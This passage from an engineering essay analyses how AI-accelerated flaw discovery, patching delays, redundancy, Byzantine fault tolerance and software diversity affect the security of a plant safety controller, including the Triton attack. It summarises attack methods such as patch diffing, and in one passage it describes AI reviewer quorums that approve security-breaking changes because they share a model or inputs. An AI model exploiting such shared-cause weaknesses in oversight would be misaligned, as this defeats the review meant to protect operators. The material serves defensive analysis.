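If K is 50 and t is a million hours, one flaw turns up every 20,000 hours, so an attacker who searches for 1,000 hours has about a 5% chance of finding one. Suppose AI makes everyone's searching ten times as productive, and the defenders spend their million hours using the new tools. The remaining flaws are ten times harder to find, but the attacker searches ten times as fast, so the chance is still 5%. In the formula, multiplying every r by ten leaves K/t unchanged. Anderson concluded that easier searching helps both sides equally in the ideal case, and that any real advantage has to come from departures from that case.

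In one such departure, the attacker gets the new tools before the defenders have used them, and the attacker's chance of success within 1,000 hours rises from 5% to 39%. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues say this was to let defenders start early. They expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as defenders did from fuzzing, but warn that the transition may be rough.

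Anderson's 2001 example is less encouraging. A lone attacker faces a defender who finds a tenth of a program's million bugs in a year. The bugs are equally hard to find, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker therefore needs only 1,000 hours to find one bug, while the defender needs about 100 million hours to find a tenth of them. The following table extends the example by speeding up both sides equally.

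| Speed of searching | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | Share of all bugs the defender misses | Attacker's bugs the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | 0.005% | 0.005 |

If a program has a limited number of flaws that are about equally hard to find, faster searching first makes the defender's position worse and then makes it much better. A tenfold speed-up leaves the attacker with about four times as many secret bugs as before, but a hundredfold speed-up leaves practically none, because the defender has found nearly all of the flaws.

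Both models assume that a flaw disappears once the defender finds it. If the defender in the last row repairs only 60% of the bugs it finds, the attacker has about 40 usable bugs instead of none. The 2002 model is just as sensitive to unrepaired flaws. If defenders know of a flaw that takes about 10,000 hours to find but leave it in place, an attacker with 1,000 hours has about a 10% chance of finding it. If searching becomes ten times faster, the chance rises to 63%, and repairing other flaws does not reduce it.

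An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to check every reported flaw and repair each real one correctly, as CERT-EU points out in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. A false alarm barely slows an attacker with a copy of the software, who can try another attack when one fails. Google reported that a criminal group had already used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and was planning mass attacks with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. Agarwal cites a May 2026 Google report that state-linked groups were asking AI models to search firmware for flaws that an attacker can exploit without logging in.

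### Whether flaws run out

The security researcher Eric Rescorla asked in 2004 whether finding security holes was a good idea. As Sistany summarises the argument, if flaws are dense, removing one barely changes the total, and an attacker will find another. The value of finding flaws therefore depends on how many there are.

Forescout's results give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered in networking stacks. The system rediscovered 40% of the known flaws. If it also found 40% of the unknown ones, its 99 confirmed flaws are about 40% of a total of roughly 250. The known and newly found flaws together number 148, so about 100 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the scanning rules came from records of earlier investigations, which presumably made the system better at finding flaws like those already known than other kinds.

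Anthropic's test supports the same conclusion. While looking for 21 known bugs, the models found 316 others in the old versions of those libraries. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and the other 127 were new. An AI judge checked these findings, and many may be harmless, but the original 21 were a small part of the bugs in those versions.

Curl comes closest to running out of flaws. Stenberg says new flaws are slowly getting harder to find, but that "we have not reached the end of this yet", and more reports came in while he was writing. This fits Anderson's formula, in which the rate of discovery keeps falling but never reaches zero. Getting this far took years of work on a program that runs in billions of devices and whose developers can publish a new version whenever they need to.

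A shutdown program that is much smaller than curl and rarely changes could do better, since a thorough search might find every flaw that matters. A formal proof could also rule out a whole class of flaws. But the controller contains a networking stack too, usually one its maker bought from someone else, and the estimate of 100 remaining flaws applies to that kind of software.

### From a fix to a repaired plant

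Sistany argues that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty, and that what matters is the share of known flaws that their owners fix. No vendor publishes that share for its own products. The nearest public figures, which Sistany cites, come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches and cover flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that nobody had touched rose from 12% to 16%. Security teams closed each case as quickly as before but had 78% more of them.

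AI can write repairs too. Sistany notes that recent research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in standard benchmarks. A plausible patch stops the original attack and passes the program's existing tests. Somebody still has to find out what else the patch affects, adapt it to older versions and get customers to install it, and Sistany thinks this work accounts for most of the expense. Sistany acknowledges that this is an argument rather than a measurement, but two recent cases support it.

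Agarwal describes how AI-assisted review in 2026 found five flaws in DCMTK, software that hospital imaging systems use, and four in libIEC61850, which carries control and protection messages inside electrical substations. Each search took less than a week, and the maintainers confirmed the reports and began publishing fixes within a day. The official advisory for DCMTK came seven weeks later, when no numbered release yet contained the fixes. The release and advisory for libIEC61850 came after 76 days.

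The company that built the imaging system or the substation device then has to put the new library into its product and test it, and the hospital or utility has to find a time to install it. IEC 61508 requires engineers who modify a safety system to analyse what the change could affect, go back to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the later checks. The 450 failure-free simulated demands that gave 95% confidence in our controller were run on the old program, so strictly speaking they have to be repeated on the new one. If each simulated demand takes 10 minutes, this means 75 hours of testing after every change, which is manageable once a year but much harder once a week.

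The plant then has to stop so the fix can be installed. If our plant shuts down for maintenance every four years, a fix that is ready at a random moment will wait two years on average, much longer than the 76 days. The owner could stop the plant early, but each shutdown and restart interrupts production and carries its own risks.

During the wait, an attacker can use the fix to look for the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Agarwal gives the example of Ivanti, a maker of remote-access equipment, which released what looked like a routine update in February 2025. Investigators believe that a Chinese-linked group studied the update and was breaking into unpatched devices by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti published a warning. A plant that cannot install a fix for two years may therefore be less safe once the fix is public than when nobody knew about the flaw.

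Some products will never be fixed. One of Forescout's targets was the firmware of a wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business. The team found seven flaws specific to the device, including administrator credentials that the owner cannot change. AI made these flaws easy to find, but no one has a practical way to remove them, so the owner can only isolate the device or replace it.

The flaws that owners leave unfixed are probably worse than average. Sistany reasons that organisations do the cheap repairs first. A repair is expensive when the flaw lies in the overall design or in something that many other parts depend on, which also makes the flaw valuable to an attacker. Exceptions include memory errors in code that reads data from the internet, which are often cheap to fix but very valuable to an attacker. The list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, since somebody has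 already confirmed and ranked everything on it.

Official rules increasingly allow some flaws to remain. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but let those in the lowest category wait until the system's next major upgrade. A flaw ranks higher if the system is exposed to the internet or there is evidence that attackers have exploited it, so a flaw in an isolated safety controller would probably rank near the bottom. This is sensible as long as the controller stays isolated, but the attackers at the petrochemical plant in 2017 reached the safety controllers by moving through other networks.

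Security certificates have a related weakness because they depend on assumptions about what attackers can do. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, evaluators can certify a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the certified level assumes an attacker to have. AI reduces the time and expertise needed, but evaluators reconsider a certificate only when the product changes or the certificate expires. The security levels in IEC 62443 also describe attackers by their means and skill, so a rating from 2020 may be based on a kind of skill that anyone can now buy for a few thousand dollars.

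### When the repair is the problem

Faster repair would close some of this gap, but repairs cause failures too. In the British study of 34 control-system incidents, 20% came from changes made while the systems were in service. The pace of change has since risen sharply. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told the newspaper that companies were installing emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing.

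That month a series of computer failures hit US airlines, banks and government networks within about a week. Many people suspected an attack, but officials have found no evidence of one. On 18 November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional committee that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", and the FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of them (CBS News, *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*). IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* counted 13 reported outages. Nine of the organisations confirmed a fault, and none of them blamed hackers. The other four reports came only from users, and two of the banks concerned said their systems were working normally.

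Microsoft has given the fullest explanation. Its email service was down worldwide for almost 24 hours from 12 November, and British hospitals cancelled some operations. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* traces the failure to a bug in an earlier fix to the company's gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. Microsoft began installing that fix in July, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that load tests missed the bug because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. The tests therefore used the wrong operational profile. On 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from another service onto the same servers while some of them were down for maintenance. As overloaded servers failed, their work shifted to the remaining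 ones, which then failed too.

On 13 November the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours after instability spread to 17 of its 22 en route control centres, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The FAA's explanation is still preliminary. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a contractor's technician was trying to install a router at a site in Arkansas without realising that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. The technician forced the installation through, and the resulting configuration sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The Transportation Secretary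 and the router maker Cisco say the two types can work together if properly integrated, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Several experts and officials think the rush to patch flaws found by AI was probably a major factor in these outages. The best evidence for this is an outage on the National Security Agency's classified network, which Clayton linked to patching of PHP, a programming language used for websites. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays that account but adds that nobody has said publicly whether AI found the flaw. Researchers had used AI to find serious flaws in PHP the month before. The two largest outages fit the theory poorly. Microsoft's faulty fix was months old, and no published account describes it as an emergency security patch. The FAA's trouble began when copper lines were replaced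 with fibre. Hurried patching may well have caused some of the smaller failures, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

The risk of a bad repair matters more for a safety system than for email. If a hurried patch has a 1% chance of silently disabling our controller's shutdown function, it adds about 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand, which is more than the 0.0067 that the plant allows in total. When serious flaws appeared in PHP, CISA told organisations to install the fixes or take their systems offline until they could. A website can go offline for an afternoon, but a plant has to stop while its safety controller is offline. If the patch is untested and the next shutdown is two years away, an operator may reasonably leave a known flaw in place and rely on keeping attackers away from the controller.

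## Redundancy and voting when some channels are hostile

Suppose the operator leaves a known flaw in our shutdown controller until the next maintenance stop, and an intruder reaches it. The intruder has to silence two of the three channels to keep the relief valve closed in an emergency. Whether the second is harder to silence than the first depends on what the channels have in common.

### The arithmetic of voting

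If each channel fails independently with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. The term 3p²(1 − p) covers the three ways two channels can fail while the third works. If p is 0.001, the vote fails about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single channel.

Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes, such as the flooded cabinet, with the beta-factor model, which assumes that they account for a fixed share β of each channel's failure probability. The vote then fails with a probability of about

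βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

If β is only 1%, the first term is 10 in a million and the second just under 3 in a million, so common causes account for more than three quarters of the total. Adding two more channels and requiring three out of five to agree would nearly eliminate the second term but leave the first unchanged.

An attack on a flaw that all the channels share is a common cause with a β of 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker will have used such a flaw to disable the controller by the time the pressure next rises. The table gives failures per million demands.

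| What can go wrong | One channel | Three channels with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults only | 1,000 | 3 |
| Faults of which 1% are common to all channels | 1,000 | 13 |
| The same faults, plus a 1% chance of an attack on a shared flaw | 10,990 | 10,013 |

In the last row, the second and third copies prevent 977 accidental failures but none of the 10,000 that the attacker causes. They also add little to the attacker's work. If it takes three weeks to develop an attack on one channel and a minute to run it, taking over a majority of the three channels takes three weeks and two minutes.

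When an attack works only some of the time, voting helps only if the attack fails more often than it succeeds. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of working on each channel, it has a 97% chance of working on at least two of three, so the attacker does slightly better against three voting channels than against one.

An attacker who controls just one channel can also do harm. If channel A never votes to open the valve, B and C must both work, and the chance that at least one of them fails is about 2,000 in a million, twice the figure for a single honest channel. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, call this a stealthy attack, which does nothing until another channel fails by accident. They leave it out of their calculations because ordinary checks on the messages would probably expose it quickly. That is reasonable for the motor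 controller they studied, whose channels report constantly. But a shutdown controller may wait years for a real demand, and a hostile channel can report the true pressure throughout. Routine tests will catch it only if the attacker's code cannot distinguish a test from an emergency.

### What extra channels expose

Each channel of our controller holds a copy of the program and the trip points, and perhaps a password for the maintenance software. An attacker who wants to read these needs to break into only one channel. Suppose each channel has an independent 5% chance of being open to attack. The chance that at least two are open, which would let the attacker control the vote, is 0.7%. The chance that at least one is open is 14%, nearly three times the figure for a single channel. Redundancy has made sabotage harder but theft easier, and the stolen information may help with later sabotage.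 Gashi and colleagues point out that someone who can read a system's inputs and outputs might use them to devise better attacks on it, or on other plants with the same equipment.

Redundant systems also contain parts that are not redundant. One is the voter, which compares the channels' outputs, and an attacker who controls it doesn't need to control any of the channels. A voter built from a few hard-wired relays gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that runs software. The computer that staff use to program the controller is harder to simplify, since its purpose is to change all three channels, and it usually runs an ordinary operating system.

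### Separate keys and the attacker's effort

Gashi and colleagues worked out how much protection three channels can give if they don't share a secret. Their example, based on an industrial system, is an electric motor with three position sensors. Each sensor sends encrypted readings down its own wire to a controller, which votes on them and sends encrypted commands back. The keys are built into the hardware and never change. An intruder could briefly tap the cables to record a few messages, spend five or ten years working out the keys elsewhere, and then return to inject forged messages. Forging messages on two of the three channels is enough to control the motor.

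Effort here means the number of keys the attacker tries. Nobody can try every key with modern encryption, so the model assumes that some flaw, such as a predictable method of choosing keys, has reduced the possibilities to a manageable number T. An attacker who tries t keys has covered a share τ = t/T of them. If all three channels use the same key, the chance of success is τ, the same as with one channel.

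If each channel has its own randomly chosen key, the attacker has to find two. The best strategy is to work on one channel until its key turns up and then start on another, because every failed attempt leaves fewer possibilities for that channel. The first key is equally likely to turn up at any attempt r, which leaves t − r attempts for the second. Adding up the chances for every r gives

t(t − 1) / 2T² ≈ τ²/2

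as long as t is no more than T. An attacker who can try a fifth of the keys therefore has a 20% chance against a shared key but only a 2% chance against separate ones. Dividing the effort equally among the three channels would lower the chance to a little over 1%.

The same formula shows how much more work separate keys cause. Effort in this table is in complete searches of the T possible keys.

| Chance of success the attacker wants | Effort with one shared key | Effort with separate keys | Increase |
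|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.63 | about 3 times |
| Certainty | 1 | 2 | 2 times |

Separate keys help most against an attacker who would accept a small chance of success, as someone with a very valuable target may well do. They also don't make theft easier in this model, because an attacker with a fixed amount of effort will spend it all on one channel until they find a key, and the chance of reading that channel is τ regardless of how many other channels there are.

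But separate keys add little if each key is weak, because an attacker who can search every possible key for one channel can probably do it twice. The advantage of separate keys also shrinks as searching becomes easier. Suppose an attacker who could cover 2% of the keys can now cover 10%. The attacker's chance of breaking a shared key rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the chance of breaking separate keys rises 25-fold, from 0.02% to 0.5%. When keys are fixed in the hardware for decades, designers have to allow for the computers that attackers will have at the end of that time.

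The model also assumes that finding one key does not help an attacker find the next. The three sensors measure the same shaft, so an attacker who has decrypted one channel knows roughly what the others contain. Small differences between the readings make this harder to exploit, but Gashi and colleagues accept that other systems may need a more complicated model. Separate keys also give no protection if all three channels use the same encryption product and it has a hidden flaw that lets the attacker skip the key search. Designers worried about this can buy each channel's encryption from a different maker.

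### Triton

A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant tested a real triplicated safety system. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, but Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues say in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that nobody has confidently confirmed the victim's name.

Each of the plant's Triconex controllers had three processor modules that ran the same logic and voted on the outputs in every cycle, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos. If one module disagreed with the other two, the controller treated it as faulty and took it out of service. This is a good defence against a stray error in one processor's memory, but not against a malicious program, because all three processors got their program from the same place.

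That place was the engineering workstation. By May 2017 the attackers had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. Around 29 May, according to Idaho National Laboratory, they used stolen administrator credentials to take over an engineering workstation in the plant's control system, which gave them more access to the safety equipment connected to it. They disguised their software as the manufacturer's own tool for reading the controllers' logs.

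The controllers could do little to distinguish the attackers from the plant's engineers. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the malware, notes that the programming protocol needed no authentication. An operator could restrict which network addresses a controller would accept connections from, but the workstation's address had to be on the list. Newer models require a digital signature on program changes, but ICS-CERT thought the attackers could get around this too, because the signing certificates are stored on the workstation.

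Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in program mode. The malware then exploited a firmware flaw to gain full privileges and add its own code. (Dragos initially reported that the attack used no vulnerability, but Jeffries and colleagues describe one that was previously unknown.) Once installed, the code accepted the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key.

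The attackers tripped a controller on 2 June and halted the refinery. The manufacturer's engineers tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, according to a 2019 investigation by E&E News. They attributed the trip to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. A safety engineer would naturally suspect a worn part when a single controller malfunctions, but that explanation left the attackers in the network for two more months.

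At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown. The plant was down for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. This time the investigators found the malware. Idaho National Laboratory says the controllers shut down because the application code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. Redundancy therefore helped expose the attack, though it did not keep the attackers out.

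I would not rely on it to do so again, because comparing processors reveals only differences between them, and a program that changed all three in the same way would pass. As the control engineer Joe Weiss wrote in Control Global's *Implications of the Triconex safety system hack* (2017), "Triple redundancy does not equal cyber security." Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since shown in test environments that the malware can do what its makers intended.

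Published accounts differ on what caused the shutdowns. The US Department of Justice says the malware caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, however, engineers shut the plant down themselves in June in response to an alert. For August, Idaho National Laboratory mentions both the failed validation check and a redundancy alarm from the main processor of the plant's burner management system. These may well be the same event, but neither description explains what the processors disagreed about.

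The attackers' purpose is also uncertain. They probably didn't want the August shutdown, since it led to their discovery, and E&E News's sources believe they meant to keep their access and wait. FireEye, the security company that investigated, pointed out that they could have stopped the plant with a simple halt command. Its researchers, quoted by TechTarget, noted that the attackers instead tried several times to install working control logic, which suggests they wanted more than a shutdown. Dragos never received the replacement logic and could not say what it would have done.

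ICS-CERT explains that disabling a safety system doesn't cause an accident by itself, because the ordinary controls still run the process. The attackers would also have had to push the plant into a dangerous state. E&E News reports that they had breached the ordinary control system too. The same people could therefore have caused both the controls and the safety system to fail, which a safety engineer would normally count as two unlikely events.

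### Parts that lie

Triton's attackers could change what a controller did, but the code they installed was faulty. A better attacker might make a compromised part behave correctly towards some of its neighbours and send false information to others. This would be a Byzantine fault, in which a part may behave in any way at all. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

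Three channels and a trusted voter can tolerate one hostile channel, because each channel gives the voter a single answer and the two honest answers form a majority. It is harder for the channels to agree among themselves. Suppose channel A reads a sensor and reports to B and C whether the pressure is high or low. B and C must settle on the same value, and if A is honest, it must be the value A reported.

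Suppose A tells B "high", and C tells B that A said "low". B cannot tell whether C is lying about A's message or A sent two different messages. If C is the liar, B must believe A and conclude "high". B receives the same messages if A is the liar, so B must conclude "high" in that case too. By the same reasoning, if A told C "low", C must conclude "low", because B might be the liar. So when A is the liar, B and C reach opposite conclusions. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep telling a consistent story.

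Digital signatures solve this problem. If A signs its messages, C cannot forge one. If A signs two contradictory messages, B and C can show them to each other, recognise that A is faulty, and fall back on an agreed default such as shutting down.

With a fourth channel, the honest channels can agree without signatures even if one channel is hostile. A sends its reading to B, C and D, each of them forwards what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If D is hostile, B and C each have two true reports and at most one false one. If A is hostile and sends "high" to B and C but "low" to D, all three have two reports of "high" and one of "low", so they agree.

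In general, tolerating f liars requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

parts, which means 4 parts for one liar, 7 for two and 10 for three. If 3f parts were enough, three parties could each play the role of f of them and so tolerate one liar among the three, which we have just seen is impossible.

Signatures lower this requirement only if messages arrive within a known time. On many networks a message may be delayed indefinitely, so the other parts cannot distinguish a hostile part that stays silent from an honest one that is slow. The system must then be able to decide after hearing from only n − f parts. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members, and at least one of these must be honest to prevent the groups from making contradictory decisions. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which gives the same bound, n > 3f. If one of four parts is hostile, any two groups of three share at least one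 honest member, but with only three parts, two groups of two may share only the hostile one.

This is the strongest case that fault tolerance covers malice. The guarantee holds for anything the faulty channel does, however improbable, and not just on average over normal use. If the engineers have implemented the method correctly, an attacker who controls one of four channels can't find a sequence of messages that splits the other three, however long they search, because none exists. The method also protects against accidents like the cracked diode on the Space Shuttle, which led healthy computers to receive different versions of the same message.

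### When more than f parts are compromised

The guarantee applies when at most f channels are hostile, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from compromising more than f. Adding a fourth channel gives the attacker more choice, because three channels contain three pairs and four contain six. If each channel has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.7% with three channels and 1.4% with four. If all four run the same program, an attack that works on one can compromise them all.

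The remaining parts also have to be right. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) emphasises that the classical theory lets faulty parts collude but assumes that every other part follows the protocol and does its own job correctly. The paper is about groups of AI reviewers that vote on changes to computer systems. All the reviewers may be genuine, reply on time and follow the voting rules, yet approve a change that breaks a security boundary, because they share a model, a prompt or a source of information. The agreement protocol would work as designed, but the decision would be wrong. Similarly, four copies of our controller with the faulty noise filter would be mathematically guaranteed to agree, but they would all ignore a real rise in pressure.

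An attacker may be able to control a vote without compromising any voter. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the fewest shared causes that together reach enough voters to carry a decision. If three of five voters must approve and three of them read the same data feed, that number is one. The paper proves that adding voters while keeping the threshold at three can never raise the number, since the same three voters are still enough. In our plant, if three of five channels read the same pressure tap, an attacker who tampers with the tap controls the vote. Raising the threshold to five out of nine would help only if the new channels had other sources.

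### Restoring replicas

Even if every channel takes separate work to compromise, a patient attacker may eventually gain control of enough of them. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) describes a system that restores every replica, or copy of the service, to a clean state at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The system can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within the same short window.

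A compromised replica can't be trusted to restore itself. In Castro and Liskov's design, a hardware timer interrupts each replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. This program restarts the replica with code it has checked. The replica then replaces the keys it shares with the others, in case an attacker has copied them, and compares its data with theirs to repair any damage.

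To succeed, an attacker must compromise more than f replicas before the first of them is restored. Suppose there are four replicas, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised on any day. Without restoration, the attacker will almost certainly control at least two by the end of a year. If the system restores every replica once a day, the attacker has to compromise two on the same day. The chance of that is about 6 in 10,000 per day, or 19% over a year. Restoring them every hour reduces the yearly chance to about 0.9%.

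Restoration temporarily takes replicas out of action, which matters for a controller that has to open a valve within 2 seconds. With four replicas, the system needs three to respond. If one is restarting and a hostile one stays silent, only two are left and the system has to wait. To keep working with f hostile replicas while k others restart, the system needs at least 3f + 2k + 1 replicas, or six when f and k are both one. An attacker may also try to lengthen the window by flooding the network to slow restoration. Castro and Liskov acknowledge this and rely on operators to detect and respond to such attacks.

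The yearly figures hold only if each compromise takes separate luck or work. If all four replicas share a flaw, an attacker may need a month to find it but only a few minutes to use it on every replica. Even hourly restoration would then be too slow, and the restored replicas would still have the flaw. For example, Triton's code appears to have existed only in the controllers' working memory, while the permanent copy of the firmware could not be altered, so a restart would probably have removed it. But the attackers still had the workstation and could have reinstalled the code as long as the key switch stayed in program mode.

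## Copies that are built differently

Restoring replicas every hour achieves little when they all have the same flaw. The usual remedy is diversity, which means deliberately building redundant parts differently, and this should keep them from sharing faults. If three teams write the programs for our controller's three channels, perhaps only one team will add the faulty noise filter, and the other two channels will outvote that team's channel.

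### Why different versions fail together

Engineers often call such channels independent, but the word has several meanings. It may mean that separate teams wrote the programs without talking to each other, or that the programs use different algorithms, languages or sensors. It may also mean statistical independence, where a failure of one channel makes a failure of another no more likely. Only statistical independence lets an engineer multiply the probabilities and conclude that two versions, each failing on 1 demand in 1,000, will fail together on 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini recall that early researchers wrote of independent teams building independent versions, in the hope that these would fail independently.

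Let θ_A(x) be the chance that version A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for version B. Suppose that on any particular input the two failures are independent. Averaging over the inputs that occur in normal use gives

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the two versions' average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the versions tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if each tends to cope where the other has trouble.

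A finished program either fails on a given input or doesn't. To give it a probability of failure, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985 treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written. θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x, which measures how hard x is. If both versions come from the same kind of development process, they have the same θ, and the covariance becomes the variance of θ. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

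Suppose two teams write versions of the same program without communicating. Each version has a 10% chance of failing on the 1% of demands that are hard, and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence would predict. Adding the second version therefore cuts failures by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

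Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different processes. Suppose half of the hard demands involve fast pressure rises and the other half involve electrical noise. The plant's owner requires team A to use an algorithm that has trouble only with fast rises, and team B to use one that has trouble only with noise. If each version fails on 20% of the demands that are hard for it, it still fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but the two never fail together. The covariance is minus one in a million, which exactly cancels Q_A · Q_B. In theory, versions that are forced to differ can therefore fail together less often than independent versions would. The model doesn't identify which algorithms have trouble with different demands.

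### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which examines radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs with those of a reference version.

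The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a certain program from California failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

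About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

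The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The study had concluded only that engineers should not calculate a system's reliability as if its versions failed independently, though diversity might still make the system more reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need.

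### Versions written by AI

Few projects could afford three separate programming teams, but AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have made extra versions very cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with these agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language to write programs from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-test screen.

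On a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues then simulated voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a voting group, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether a circle of a given size can contain three points. Many programs checked the size of the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written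 by models from several AI companies. Some other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others sharing ten more failures. Voting gave little protection against the larger fault. A program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of containing it, and a majority of the programs contain it in 31% of random groups of three and about 27% of groups of five. The average number of failures fell so much mainly because one program failed 10,469 times and the other members of its groups outvoted it. Without that program, voting would have reduced the average only from 173 failures to about 136.

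In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found that AI-written programs fail together. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 27% if all three programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs (3.4 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.0), though part of this difference comes from the larger number of edge-case tests. Attackers often start with edge cases, so defenders most need the versions to differ there.

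Mixing programs from different sources can help much more. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired AI-written programs with programs people had submitted to a contest website before AI models were common. A pair failed only when both programs did. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program, for two number puzzles.

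| Pair | "3n+1", programs failing on 1 test in 10,000 | "Factovisors", programs failing on 1 test in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In some groups of "3n+1" programs, mixed pairs failed less often than independent programs would have, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. But the mixed "Factovisors" pairs failed about 250 times as often as independent programs would have. The human programs came from people working without AI, whereas a human team hired today may deliver code written by the same model that wrote the company's other version.

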